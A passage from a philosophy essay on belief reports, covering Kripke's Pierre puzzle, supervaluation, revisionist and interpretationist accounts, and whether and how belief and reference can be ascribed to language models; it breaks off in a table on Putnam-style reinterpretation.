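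Hodgson counts preserving this inference as an advantage of the several-propositions account. If Chet and Tim believe the same candidate proposition, there is something they both believe. In the Fregean version, though, the propositions contain ways of thinking, so we have to pair them correctly. If Claire believes a proposition containing the way of thinking that comes from the stories, then she and Pierre believe the same thing only if we also choose his "Londres" way of thinking and it matches hers closely enough. So the account needs coordination between reports, as supervaluation does.

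Hodgson makes a similar point against a proposal Buchanan published in 2010. Buchanan suggested that the words after "that" stand for a *type* of proposition. Someone who says that every beer is in the bucket stands in a certain relation to the type, while someone who believes it believes some proposition of that type. Applied to Pierre in a Fregean way, this gives the same results as "in some way or other", because at least one of the propositions he believes is of the type "London is pretty". But Buchanan accepted that, on this proposal, the things we say are not the things we fundamentally believe, which makes it hard to explain how Claire can say that London is pretty and Pierre can believe what she said. In *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?*, Buchanan went on to argue that belief itself may relate people to things other than propositions. This might restore the connection between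 what Claire says and what Pierre believes, but only by changing the usual view of belief.

Schiffer raised a related objection to supervaluation, about reports of what people say. Al points and tells Bob, "Ben was there." Bob later points in the same direction and says, "Al said that Ben was there." If we make "there" precise by choosing an exact region of space, Bob's report is true only if Al said that Ben was in that region. Al didn't say this of any exact region, so Bob's report seems to be false on every choice, although it is obviously true. Similarly, if a friend reports, "Marta said that Pierre believes that London is pretty", we might object that Marta never said anything about Pierre's "Londres" notion alone.

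Keefe and Weatherson reply that we should make Al's remark and Bob's report precise together, choosing the same region for "there" in both. García-Carpintero replies that "there" can refer to something different in Bob's report, a region *as Al picked it out*, which is itself imprecise. Either reply would work for Marta. If we choose the same notions for her remark and her friend's report of it, it is true on every choice that she said that Pierre believes that London is pretty, although what she said is true on some choices and false on others. So a report of what a speaker said can be determinately true even if it is indeterminate whether the speaker was right.

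### Reasoning from one report to another

Crimmins and Perry warned that even repeating a belief report can be a mistake if the conversation has shifted from one of Pierre's notions to the other. If nothing selects either notion, the conversation can't shift between them, but we can make the same mistake in completing the report, so we must complete it the same way each time.

The paper that discusses "heavier than" gives an example of such a connection. A community develops its own theory of complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\" instead of "i" and "−i". The two roots have exactly the same structure, so nothing determines which of them is our i. But the community accepts that / and \\ are different numbers, so if we take "/" to stand for i, we must take "\\" to stand for −i. Two reports in one conversation about Pierre may limit each other's interpretation in the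 same way. If they do, the inference from "Pierre believes that London is pretty" to the same report is safe.

Kripke's New York argument is a harder test. Suppose we report, with no cue to how Pierre thinks of London, that he believes that if New York is pretty, London is too, and that he believes that London is not pretty. If only his "Londres" notion counts, the first report is true and the second is false. If only his "London" notion counts, it is the other way round. Both reports are true only if both notions count. Even then, he doesn't believe that New York is not pretty.

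If belief reports mean by default that someone believes a proposition "in some way or other", then Pierre believes both premises of a simple argument without drawing the conclusion. We then have to follow Salmón in giving up the principle that a careful thinker will draw it. The several-propositions account can avoid this result if we consider only one notion at a time. But a hearer who interprets one premise using the "Londres" notion and the other using the "London" notion will wrongly think that Pierre is reasoning badly. Hodgson's condition for understanding a speaker doesn't rule out mixing the notions in this way.

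For a supervaluationist, the result depends on whether counting both notions is an admissible choice. If it is, it is indeterminate whether Pierre believes both premises, and whether he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. If it isn't, it is determinately false that he has contradictory beliefs, because neither notion on its own gives him both beliefs. The three reports in the table are indeterminate either way, since each is true under one notion alone and false under the other.

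There are reasons to allow the choice of both notions at once. Goodman and Lederman pointed out that we can naturally say that Lois believes two contradictory things, and someone who has just told Pierre's whole story might say the same about him. But someone who wants to defend Pierre's logic will insist on considering one notion at a time. If the speaker has no part of his story in mind, she hasn't decided whether to allow both notions at once either, so it can be indeterminate which choices are admissible as well as which one is correct.

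## Which mental state the word "believes" reports

Suppose a speaker makes clear that she means the notion of London that Pierre formed by living there. While he is asleep, she says that he believes that London is not pretty. Her report is false if "believes" reports a thought he is having at that moment, but true if it reports an opinion he keeps while he sleeps. So we can know which notion of London she means and still not know what she is claiming, because "believes" may leave open which mental state she means.

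### Judgements, opinions and degrees of confidence

An occurrent judgement is an event in which someone consciously takes something to be the case. A standing belief persists while the believer is asleep or thinking about something else. In English, a speaker's wording usually settles which of the two is meant. "Pierre believes" normally describes a standing belief, and nobody would call the report false because Pierre was asleep. To report a judgement, a speaker would say that something has just struck him.

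The word "believes" also leaves open how confident the believer is. Suppose Claire thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain on the day she visits London, and a friend says that Claire believes that it will rain. The report is true if being more confident than not is enough, and false if she must have made up her mind. The word itself sets no threshold, and the one that hearers apply may depend on whether they are wondering if she will pack an umbrella or if she will cancel the trip. A more careful friend would say that Claire believes that it will *probably* rain, which makes the uncertainty part of the proposition she believes. The same state of mind can therefore be reported as a weak attitude to one proposition or as a firm belief in another.

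Philosophers also disagree about what a standing belief is. According to dispositionalism, someone believes a thing if they have the right pattern of dispositions to act, feel and reason. According to representationalism, they believe it if a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Beliefs as Crimmins and Perry describe them, with notions and ideas as parts, are representations of this kind. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel defends dispositionalism, partly because he thinks representationalism assumes too much about how the mind is organised.

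The two views can disagree about a report. Juliet sincerely says that black and white students are equally intelligent, but her reactions to her students show a bias against the black ones. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, notes that Schwitzgebel places Juliet between believing and not believing that black students are less intelligent, because she has only part of the pattern. Tamar Gendler holds that Juliet believes the students are equally intelligent but also has a more automatic state, an "alief", that they are not. *Believe It or Not* (2016) lists three ways to explain conduct that doesn't fit someone's beliefs. We can question the person's rationality, question whether she has a unified mind, or add a second kind of state, as Gendler does.

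Dispositionalism and representationalism are rival theories of belief, and speakers don't choose between them when they use the word "believes". A colleague who says that Juliet believes that her students are equals has probably never thought about the difference. Perhaps one theory correctly describes what the word has always stood for, in which case the colleague's report has a definite content that the colleague couldn't spell out. If nothing in our use of the word favours either theory, "believes" is indeterminate between the two states, as "heavier than" was between greater mass and greater weight before Newton. Most reports would have the same truth value on both theories, but the one about Juliet might not.

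### What someone in fact believes

In *Two Concepts of Belief*, Seymour distinguishes two uses of "believes". In the *material* use, a speaker reports what someone in fact believes, whether or not that person knows it. In the *intentional* use, the speaker tries to reproduce the believer's own conception as faithfully as possible. The speaker also assumes that the believer has first-person authority, meaning that the believer can recognise the belief as their own and would accept the report if they understood its language.

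Suppose a student believes that all the philosophy teachers at the Université de Montréal are very good. Seymour teaches there, so in the material use he can say the student believes that he is good, even if she doesn't know where he works and isn't impressed by him. In the intentional use, this report would be false. Similarly, Oedipus believes that he will marry Jocasta, who is his mother. In the material use, he believes that he will marry his mother, even though he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother.

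Seymour argues that the material use is not just the *de re* reading, on which the speaker doesn't try to convey how the believer thinks of the thing, though these examples might suggest that it is. He describes a woman who accepts that whales are mammals but who, whenever she sees a whale, takes it for a big fish and exclaims that this sort of animal is not a mammal. He thinks we may conclude that, as a matter of fact, she also believes that whales are not mammals. This report looks *de dicto* because it is about whales in general and contains no name or pronoun. The example is not fully convincing, because one could say that she has only a series of beliefs about particular animals.

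The two uses may differ in the content they ascribe or only in the attitude. First-person authority concerns the attitude, since it concerns how the believer stands to her own belief. But Seymour explains the two uses by a difference in what the report relates her to. On his view, a belief report relates a person to a sentence, which has both a content and a linguistic meaning. The content determines the circumstances in which the sentence is true, and the linguistic meaning is something like the paraphrase a speaker would give of it. The material use relates the believer to the content, and the intentional use relates her to the linguistic meaning.

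Seymour's explanation and the criterion can conflict. Suppose Oedipus has repressed a thought that he would put exactly as "I am going to marry my mother". A report in those words captures his conception, so it could be intentional by Seymour's explanation. But Oedipus would not recognise the belief as his own, so it is material by the criterion. Seymour himself says that repression, not the swap of "his mother" for "Jocasta", makes Oedipus disown the belief. It seems better to ask separately whether a report must match the believer's conception and whether it implies that he knows he has the belief. Only the second question is purely about the attitude.

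In the student's case the proposition changes too, because her own belief is about all the teachers in a department and the report ascribes to her a belief about one man. Seymour cannot allow every such step, because in elementary logic a false statement implies every statement, so anyone with one false belief would then believe everything. He restricts the material use to consequences that the speaker wants to take for granted, but gives no rule for identifying them.

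### Whether a true report must match a belief

If it is true that the student believes that Seymour is good, her case breaks a rule that most of the theories discussed so far have followed. Crimmins and Perry, Salmón, and Goodman and Lederman all require the believer to be in some inner state whose content is the proposition that the embedded sentence expresses. They disagree only about what else the report requires. Rachel Goodman, in *Do Acquaintance Theorists Have an Attitude Problem?*, calls the shared rule the tracking assumption. (She is not the Goodman who wrote with Lederman.) It amounts to this:

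"A believes that S" is true ⇔ A has a belief whose content is the proposition that S

Here, a belief's content is whatever a good theory of the mind would assign to it. Rachel Goodman argues that everyday belief reports might not match that assignment.

Her first argument concerns singular thoughts, which are about a thing directly rather than about whatever fits some description. Philosophers have usually held that a singular thought requires some real contact with its object, such as having seen it. Given the tracking assumption, one can learn how much contact is necessary from which reports are true. But less contact seems necessary as one considers more reports. Lucy can believe that Obama is from Hawaii even if she has only seen him on television. A man who finds footprints by his fire escape can know that you used it to break in, though he has no idea who you are.

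Finally, consider Gerard, a rich eccentric who wants to leave his money to a stranger. His friends will toss a coin. The money will go to the first boy born at St Mary's Hospital the next day if the coin lands heads, or to the first girl if it lands tails. Gerard has convinced himself that it will land heads. The next day, before the toss, his friends learn that the boy's mother is French, and one of them says, "Gerard believes the French woman's baby will end up inheriting the money."

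This seems true. Since Gerard knows nothing about a French woman, her remark must be about the baby himself, not Gerard's description of him. By the tracking assumption, Gerard has a singular thought about a baby he has never seen or heard of. If that is possible, any description is enough for a singular thought, and no useful difference remains between singular thoughts and others. Goodman wants to keep the difference, so she gives up the tracking assumption.

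That argument won't persuade anyone who is happy to lose the difference, but Goodman has another. Susan and Gemma are at a party, where Susan recognises a writer whose work their friend Jim admires. Gemma wouldn't know the writer by sight, so Susan says that Jim believes the next Booker Prize will go to the woman in the red jacket. If Gemma had known of the writer's work, Susan would have identified her by a novel reviewed in *The New Yorker*. Susan's words depend on what Gemma can recognise, while Jim's belief stays the same. Goodman concludes that the words are a poor guide to the belief's content.

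This example shows less than the case of Gerard. A defender of the tracking assumption can say that Jim has a singular thought about the writer and that Susan's description merely tells Gemma who the writer is. The example counts against the assumption only if Jim thinks of the writer as whoever wrote that novel.

Reports of speech support Goodman better. Suppose François says that chartreuse is Maria's favourite colour. Someone talking to a person who doesn't know the word can point to a chartreuse dress and truly say that François said that the colour of that dress is Maria's favourite. Nobody would infer that "chartreuse" means "the colour of that dress". If reports with "said" can use words that differ in meaning from the speaker's, it would be surprising if reports with "believes" never could.

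Goodman therefore holds that "believes" stands for stricter relations in some contexts and looser ones in others. In a loose context, the report may be true if Gerard merely has a general belief whose truth depends on whether this particular baby inherits. Kent Bach goes further, holding that "A believes that p" can be true even if p is not among the things A believes. For Goodman, if the report is true, Gerard does believe the proposition, but believing it requires less than philosophers have assumed.

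In *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, Openshaw defends a similar view, and writes "believes+" for the one underlying relation that matters to a theory of the mind. In a philosophical discussion, the ordinary word "believes" may come to stand for that relation. Openshaw compares this with David Lewis's suggestion that merely mentioning a sceptical doubt can raise the standard for knowledge. If so, by asking whether Gerard *really* has a belief about that baby, a philosopher may change what "believes" stands for, and then correctly answer "no" without contradicting Gerard's friend.

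### Pete and Ann

*Revisionist reporting* (Blumberg and Lederman, 2020) gives a definite answer to how loose the relation can be. In one example, Pete, a tennis expert, believes that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. Ann is six, but Pete has never heard of her. Her aunt Jane wants her father, Jim, to sign her up for lessons, and tells him, "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons."

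Unlike Gerard, who had a description that fitted only one baby, Pete has no belief about Ann under any description, yet Jane's remark is natural. Blumberg and Lederman call it a revisionist report, because it ascribes to Pete what follows from his beliefs once we revise them with further information. They treat such reports as shorthand for what the believer would believe if he joined the conversation and knew what the speakers know.

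They write "believe\*" for the underlying state, and use this condition, given here in a simplified notation:

"A believes that S" is true at world w, given question Q ⇔ Rev(B, Q(w)) ⊆ p

B is the set of possible worlds compatible with what A believes\* at w. Q is a question that the context supplies, and Q(w) is its true answer. Rev(B, Q(w)) is the set of worlds that remains when we revise A's beliefs with that answer, and "⊆ p" means that p, the proposition S expresses, is true in all of those worlds.

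In every world in B, each six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. In some of these worlds Ann is six, in others she is older, and in others she doesn't exist. Suppose Q is "Is Ann six?". The true answer is "yes", so we keep only the worlds in B in which she is six. In all of these she can learn in ten lessons, so Jane's report is true. If Q is instead a trivial question, whose answer rules nothing out, B stays the same and includes worlds in which Ann cannot learn in ten lessons, so the report is false.

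The theory uses a question instead of a fixed piece of information because speakers may not know the answer. Suppose a doctor thinks that people with blood type AB should avoid gluten and those with type O should eat it. Fred has one of these types, but his visitors don't know which. They can say that the doctor *might* think that Fred shouldn't eat gluten, depending on his blood type. Speakers may also be wrong about the answer. In another version of the tennis story, Jane and Jim think that Ann is five and that Pete's view is about five-year-olds. Blumberg and Lederman judge that Jane's report is still true, since Ann is in fact six.

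Revising someone's beliefs also has to involve more than adding to them. Suppose Pete thinks that the only six-year-old is a boy called Jonny. Then Ann is not six in any world in B, so keeping only the worlds in which she is six would leave none. Every proposition is trivially true in all the worlds of an empty set, so it would follow that Pete believes that Ann is an extraterrestrial. Instead, we must look at the worlds that Pete would find most plausible among those in which Ann is six.

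This has a surprising result if Pete knows of Ann but mistakenly thinks that she is five, and thinks that only six-year-olds can learn so quickly. He then believes\* that she cannot learn in ten lessons. But if the question is still "Is Ann six?", it is true that he "believes" that she can and false that he "believes" that she cannot. Blumberg and Lederman consider counting a report as true if either his original or his revised beliefs support it. Both reports would then be true, but it would be false that he believes that Ann can and cannot learn. They prefer to keep the principle that someone who believes two things believes their conjunction. Their choice seems to have a serious drawback, since Jim would reasonably feel misled if he learned that Pete had already considered Ann and thought her too young.

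Nobody would tell Jim that Pete believes that Ann is six, although this also follows from the revised beliefs. Blumberg and Lederman propose that a revisionist report is inappropriate if any part of what it ascribes already follows from the information used for the revision. They count such a report as inappropriate but true, to protect simple inferences. For example, if Pete believes that anything that can learn tennis in ten lessons is a mammal, it should follow from Jane's report that he believes that Ann is a mammal, even though this would be odd to say. But then "Pete doesn't believe that Ann is six" is false in the same context, although Jane would say exactly that if Jim asked. Like Salmón, they have to explain away a denial that seems plainly true. They could answer that Jim's question changes the context, so that the revision no longer uses Ann's age.

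A reviewer raised a more basic objection. If someone answered Jane, "Really? But Pete doesn't even think Ann exists", she would withdraw her remark, which suggests that it was false. Blumberg and Lederman reply that, by this test, many reports that philosophers accept would also be false. When a general says that the shortest man should charge first, his soldiers can say of the colleague who is shortest that the general thinks he should charge first, though they might withdraw this on hearing that the general has no idea who the shortest man is. The reply shows that the two kinds of report are either both true or both false, but doesn't rule out that both are false. Blumberg and Lederman allow for this, and point out that even if the reports are false, we need something like their theory to explain why only some of them are acceptable.

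A comparison with dreams supports Blumberg and Lederman's idea of a shorthand. John believes that whoever is reviewing his paper is a bald man in his nineties. The reviewer is in fact Bill, who is in his twenties, and we can say that John thinks that Bill is a bald man in his nineties. If John had only *dreamed* that his reviewer was such a man, we could not say that he dreamed that Bill was. Blumberg and Lederman suggest that it is natural to extend talk of a lasting state to what someone is disposed to believe, but not to extend talk of a conscious episode this way. If they are right, revisionist reports depend on our understanding "believes" as a word for a lasting state.

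They don't say what determines the question, so their theory has the same gap as theories on which the context supplies a perspective. They do suggest that normal contexts might supply the trivial question, which would make the strict relation the default. With that default, someone who mentions Pete's view of Ann with no question in mind would say something false unless Pete had thought about her. For ways of thinking, by contrast, the natural default was the permissive "in some way or other".

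### The priest and the deacon

In these cases, the speaker and the believer have different information. Curry describes a disagreement between two people who have the same information about the believer. A Catholic parishioner says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she goes to Mass every Sunday and thoughtfully professes her faith. Her priest and her deacon know everything about how she thinks, feels and behaves. The deacon says she doesn't believe that Jesus rose from the dead and wants to persuade her, while the priest says she does and wants to strengthen her belief.

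Curry starts from interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. Its defenders have usually named one standard for the best interpretation. For Donald Davidson, the best interpretation is the one that makes the person most intelligible as a rational agent. For Daniel Dennett, it is the one that best predicts what she does, and for Bruno Mölder, it is the one that fits the community's standards. Curry replies that people ascribe beliefs for all these purposes and others, such as judging someone, regulating their behavior, or impressing friends. Different standards suit different purposes, and Curry sees no reason to think that a single standard always determines what a person believes.

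Some evidence suggests that people apply more than one standard. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* compares Sally, who has left her marble in a basket, with George, a conspiracy theorist who might dismiss Air Force One as a fake meant to fool the public. If Sally looked for her marble in a box instead, we would conclude that we were wrong about what she believed. George's peers would react differently if his behaviour did not fit his theory.

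According to Curry, a belief ascription is true if the person's dispositions fit the ascriber's own model of the belief, so both the priest and the deacon speak truly. Similarly, a raspberry may be dull red for a human and a brighter colour for a bear, without either misperceiving it. Curry doubts that people have special authority about their own beliefs and holds that the parishioner merely has a third model, whereas on Seymour's intentional use it would be natural to settle the question by asking her.

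The obvious reply is that one core state lies behind all this variety. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists count a state as a belief only if the norm of truth governs it. On this view, either the parishioner regards the resurrection as something that happened or she doesn't, and her attendance at Mass is only evidence. The fact may be complicated, since she might be 55 per cent confident or have two conflicting states that guide different parts of her life, but it would be the same fact for the priest and the deacon.

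Curry accepts part of this. A model on which people believe in the resurrection if they support the Alabama football team would not be a model of *belief*, because any model of belief must concern taking the world to be some way. Curry also distinguishes the attitudes we ascribe in daily life from the cognitive states psychologists study, and allows that those cognitive states may not depend on who does the ascribing.

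A core state explains the variety well in Pete's case, where what he believes\*, together with a question and its answer, determines whether Jane's report is true. It explains less about the parishioner. If psychologists found that she was 55 per cent confident, the priest could say that this is enough for someone who keeps coming to Mass, and the deacon could say that it is not. Each would be making a definite claim by his own standard. But if their bishop asked whether she believes in the resurrection, with neither standard in mind, the two men could not work out which answer to give even from her exact degree of confidence.

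## What would fix the content of a language model's belief

The priest and the deacon disagree about whether the parishioner believes that Jesus rose from the dead, but they agree about who she is and whom the belief would concern. When someone reports what a language model believes, both the identity of the believer and the subject of the belief are open to question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where to go on holiday, reads the answer and says, "It believes that London is pretty." The sentence has the same form as the one about Pierre, but we still need to establish what "it" refers to and what connects anything inside a computer with London.

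A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the program turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in many layers, drawing on earlier words each time. These temporary numbers are called activations, and how they change depends on the weights, which are lasting numbers set by training. During training, the program predicts enormous amounts of existing text, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. Developers usually then train it further, using ratings of its answers, to make it better at conversation. To write a reply, the program selects a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

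We can ask who the believer is, which proposition it believes, and how it thinks of the thing the proposition is about. In Pierre's case, nobody doubted that the believer was Pierre or that his beliefs were about London, so the argument could be about how he thought of the city.

### Who the believer is

A popular model takes part in many conversations at once. Suppose it calls London beautiful in one and ugly in another, where the user began differently. If the believer is the model itself, meaning the weights, it seems to contradict itself, as Pierre does, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers only disagree with each other.

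Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for believers that belong to conversations, or at least for "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they have real minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons. He rejects the model as the believer because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too variably for any single set of beliefs to describe it. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may run first in New York, then in Texas and then in California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. The "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, is more promising, but a company may switch to a different model partway through the conversation. Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of virtual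 instances that carry on the same conversation one after another.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. Each new word requires a separate pass through the weights, and in Birch's view little connects one pass with the next except the transcript, so a conversational partner who lasts from one reply to the next is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism about characters. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each pass also draws on stored results of earlier ones. They calculate that a fairly small model has 64,000 such connections to draw on at the 101st word of a text. Their reply answers the claim that only the transcript carries over, but it leaves open how much connection a lasting believer needs.

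Another candidate is the character that the model portrays. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and further training brings out one of them, the Assistant, which users then interact with. The character can change within a conversation. Chalmers has heard from people whose chatbot gradually became a being that called itself conscious, which he names "Aura". Aura might be a new believer or the old one with a new personality. Beckmann and Butlin compare this case to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who remained the same person after an iron rod passed through his brain and changed his character. They also note that Aura keeps access to everything the Assistant had processed, which favours a single believer. But they don't rule out that each character in a conversation is a separate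 believer, or that the mechanisms producing the Assistant are one believer across all conversations.

Whether we ascribe a belief to a model's weights or to a single conversation can affect whether the report is true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a model's apparent degree of belief changes as it reasons about a question, so we may sometimes want to ascribe a belief to one conversation but not to the weights. The setting often shows which is meant. A user who complains about the answer she just got is probably talking about this conversation, and an engineer who compares last year's model with this year's is talking about the weights. If a speaker hasn't thought about the difference, her report can be indeterminate in a way that reports about Pierre never were, because nothing settles whose belief it is about.

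### Karl's beliefs, in his words and in ours

Something has to give any believer's beliefs their content. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) states the general problem by imagining a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl, but at first we don't know what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. We have to use the physical facts to "solve for the rest".

Lewis was responding to Donald Davidson, whose interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that an interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together, because neither can be known without the other. If Karl looks at a dry street and says "Es regnet", he may mean that it is raining and be mistaken, or mean that it is dry and be right.

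Lewis asks for the content of Karl's beliefs twice, once as Karl would express it and once as we would. Each entry has roughly this form:

Karl believes to degree d, at time t, what "…" expresses in context c

We fill the gap with a sentence from Karl's language in one list and a sentence from our language in the other. If Karl were Pierre, our list would contain "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty", which looks like a contradiction. His own list would contain "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty", which shows how he could believe both without noticing a conflict. So a believer's own words can show something about how he thinks that a report in our words leaves out. They don't always, since Peter would use the name "Paderewski" for both of his ways of thinking of the pianist.

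The two lists may differ even for a language model that writes English, because its activations are not in English. To know what the model believes, and not only what it tends to write, we may have to interpret its activations too.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he posed the problem too individualistically. Karl belongs to a kind of creature, and what one of his states amounts to depends partly on how such states work in others of that kind. This is harder to apply to a conversation with a chatbot, because the relevant others could be the model's other conversations, different models, or the people whose writing it learned from.

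### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to computers. His version starts from computational facts about the system, such as its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. We can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, whereas nobody has known Karl's brain in the detail Lewis imagined.

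Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a research goal. A second system would take in these facts and list what the first one believes, wants or supposes from moment to moment. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log could not record every attitude, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. He associates active judgements with activations and standing beliefs with weights.

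The log has to contain whole propositions and the system's attitudes towards them. If we know only that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, we can't tell whether it is representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Even the complete proposition is not enough, since the system could believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it.

Suppose a log contains the entry "Judge: London is pretty". Like a report about Pierre, this belief report can leave open how the model thinks of London. The log could add a label for the internal state involved, much as Lewis asked for Karl's own words, but we first need a reason to write "London" in the entry at all.

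### What a state responds to and what it does

Chalmers finds two principles in many theories of mental content. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, so neurons that fire when edges are in view represent edges. Researchers look for information in a language model with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read some fact from the model's activations. Probes have recovered the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from a model trained only on lists of moves.

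But a probe can't always show which of two things a state represents. Text about London usually contains a name for London, so a state that responds to one will also respond to the other. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar difficulty about truth. Even if a probe can separate the true statements in a test from the false ones, the model might instead be representing which statements experts widely believe, since nearly all statements with one property also have the other.

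The other principle is that what a state represents depends on its use, meaning the processing and behaviour it leads to. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. If strengthening a state made a model recommend walks along the Thames, that would be some evidence that the state represents London. Use also works better than information for abstract things such as addition and democracy. But Chalmers says that use often leaves many indeterminacies, and that theorists increasingly appeal to both use and information. Combining them doesn't help much with London if the model handles only text, because its input and output about the city are all words.

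On a third kind of theory, a state represents what evolution selected it to track. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states represent such objects because responding to them helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for the theory to apply to language models, even though training changes the weights in a chosen direction and not at random. One could say that training selected the "London" state for helping to predict words, or for keeping track of London and *thereby* helping to predict words. If the model does predict words by keeping track of London, both answers are true, and the theory needs a further rule to choose between them.

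According to interpretationism, which Curry applies to people, what a system believes depends instead on how well ascribing beliefs and desires explains the behaviour of the whole system. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald compare a falling apple with someone buying coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts it more accurately. But the buyer's desire for coffee explains the purchase far more simply than cell biology could. An interpretationist can therefore ascribe a belief about London to a model without finding a state that stands for London, provided no other interpretation explains the model's outputs equally well.

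### Names borrowed from people

A photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not her sister because she was the one in front of the camera. Perhaps a model's states are likewise about whatever caused them. A model that reads only text has never encountered London, but people who have encountered it wrote the text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this chain of causes may be enough to make the model's states about London.

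*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) develops the idea for words. In its example, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you the same sentence. Gödel proved this, but the only sentence Luke has read about Peano made the same mistake, so his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing, because Luke has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model trained on that sentence has joined the community too, its word "Peano" also refers to Peano, even though the model has never met him and has nothing right about him.

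Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can join a linguistic community. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires, and that deferring to other people's usage also requires an intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership too easy. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a small child can refer to things with at most an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models have even that, but it seems right that we shouldn't require more of a model than of a child.

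If the theory works, it explains why the model's word "London" refers to London and not to Paris, but it doesn't make every reference definite. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from all of them, and that its reference could therefore be quite indeterminate. "Football", for instance, might stand for different games in different parts of the text. They add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

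Something can also produce meaningful words without having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald note that a photocopier can produce copies of the name "Shakespeare" that refer to the poet, although it has no beliefs about him. They argue that a model's sentences, even new ones, might get their meaning from human writing in a similar way. But some of the names a model produces seem not to come from human writing. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed at the end of the Terror in France. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had called him that before.

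Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of why the new name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre is that the model intends it to. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead appeals to what the designers intended, and rejects the idea that models' names refer through human chains of communication. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with users, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. Appealing to the user's intentions faces a similar problem, because a random process might produce the same prompt.

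Given direct reference, believing that Marion Starlight was executed is the same as believing that Robespierre was. A user who knows the history but hasn't guessed that Marion Starlight is Robespierre is in the same position as Jones with "Cicero" and "Tully". If the explanation in terms of intentions is right, the model is not in that position, because it introduced "Marion Starlight" as a substitute for "Robespierre".

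Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead treats a chatbot's words as literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction. "It believes that London is pretty" would then resemble a statement about what a character in a novel believes, which could explain why the report seems natural. But fictions leave much open, and there may be no answer to how the character thinks of London if the conversation hasn't supplied one.

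### Words or the world

Chalmers raises the worry that a pure language model's attitudes may mainly be about words, because the model learns to predict words and acts by producing them. It might believe only that "pretty" is a likely word after "London is", and have no opinion about the city.

Chalmers calls the question tricky, but thinks models can at least represent the structure of the world outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, as scientists do about things too small to see. Researchers have found that the activations for place names in some models form a pattern that resembles a map. The worry about learning from text alone is also less pressing for the many current systems that take in images as well.

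These replies make it hard to hold that models represent *only* words. But they don't show that any particular state represents a city rather than a word, since a person can believe both that London is pretty and that "London" has six letters. One test is to change the word while keeping the city the same. If one state responds to "London", "Londres" and a photograph of Tower Bridge, it is probably not just about a word. Experiments have found some states shared between languages and others that seem tied to particular words. A model with unconnected states for "London" and "Londres" might be in much the same position as Pierre.

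### London and Paris exchanged

Even if a model's states represent cities, its outputs alone may not determine which cities they represent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a set of sentences always has many interpretations that fit it equally well. The table gives a small example, in which "ordinary" and "exchanged" are two interpretations of the same four expressions.

| Expression | Ordinary | Exchanged |
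|---|---|---|
| "London" | stands for London | stands for Paris |
| "Paris" | stands for Paris | stands for London |
| "is on the Thames" | true of London only | true of Paris only |
| "is north of" | relates London to Paris | relates Paris to London |

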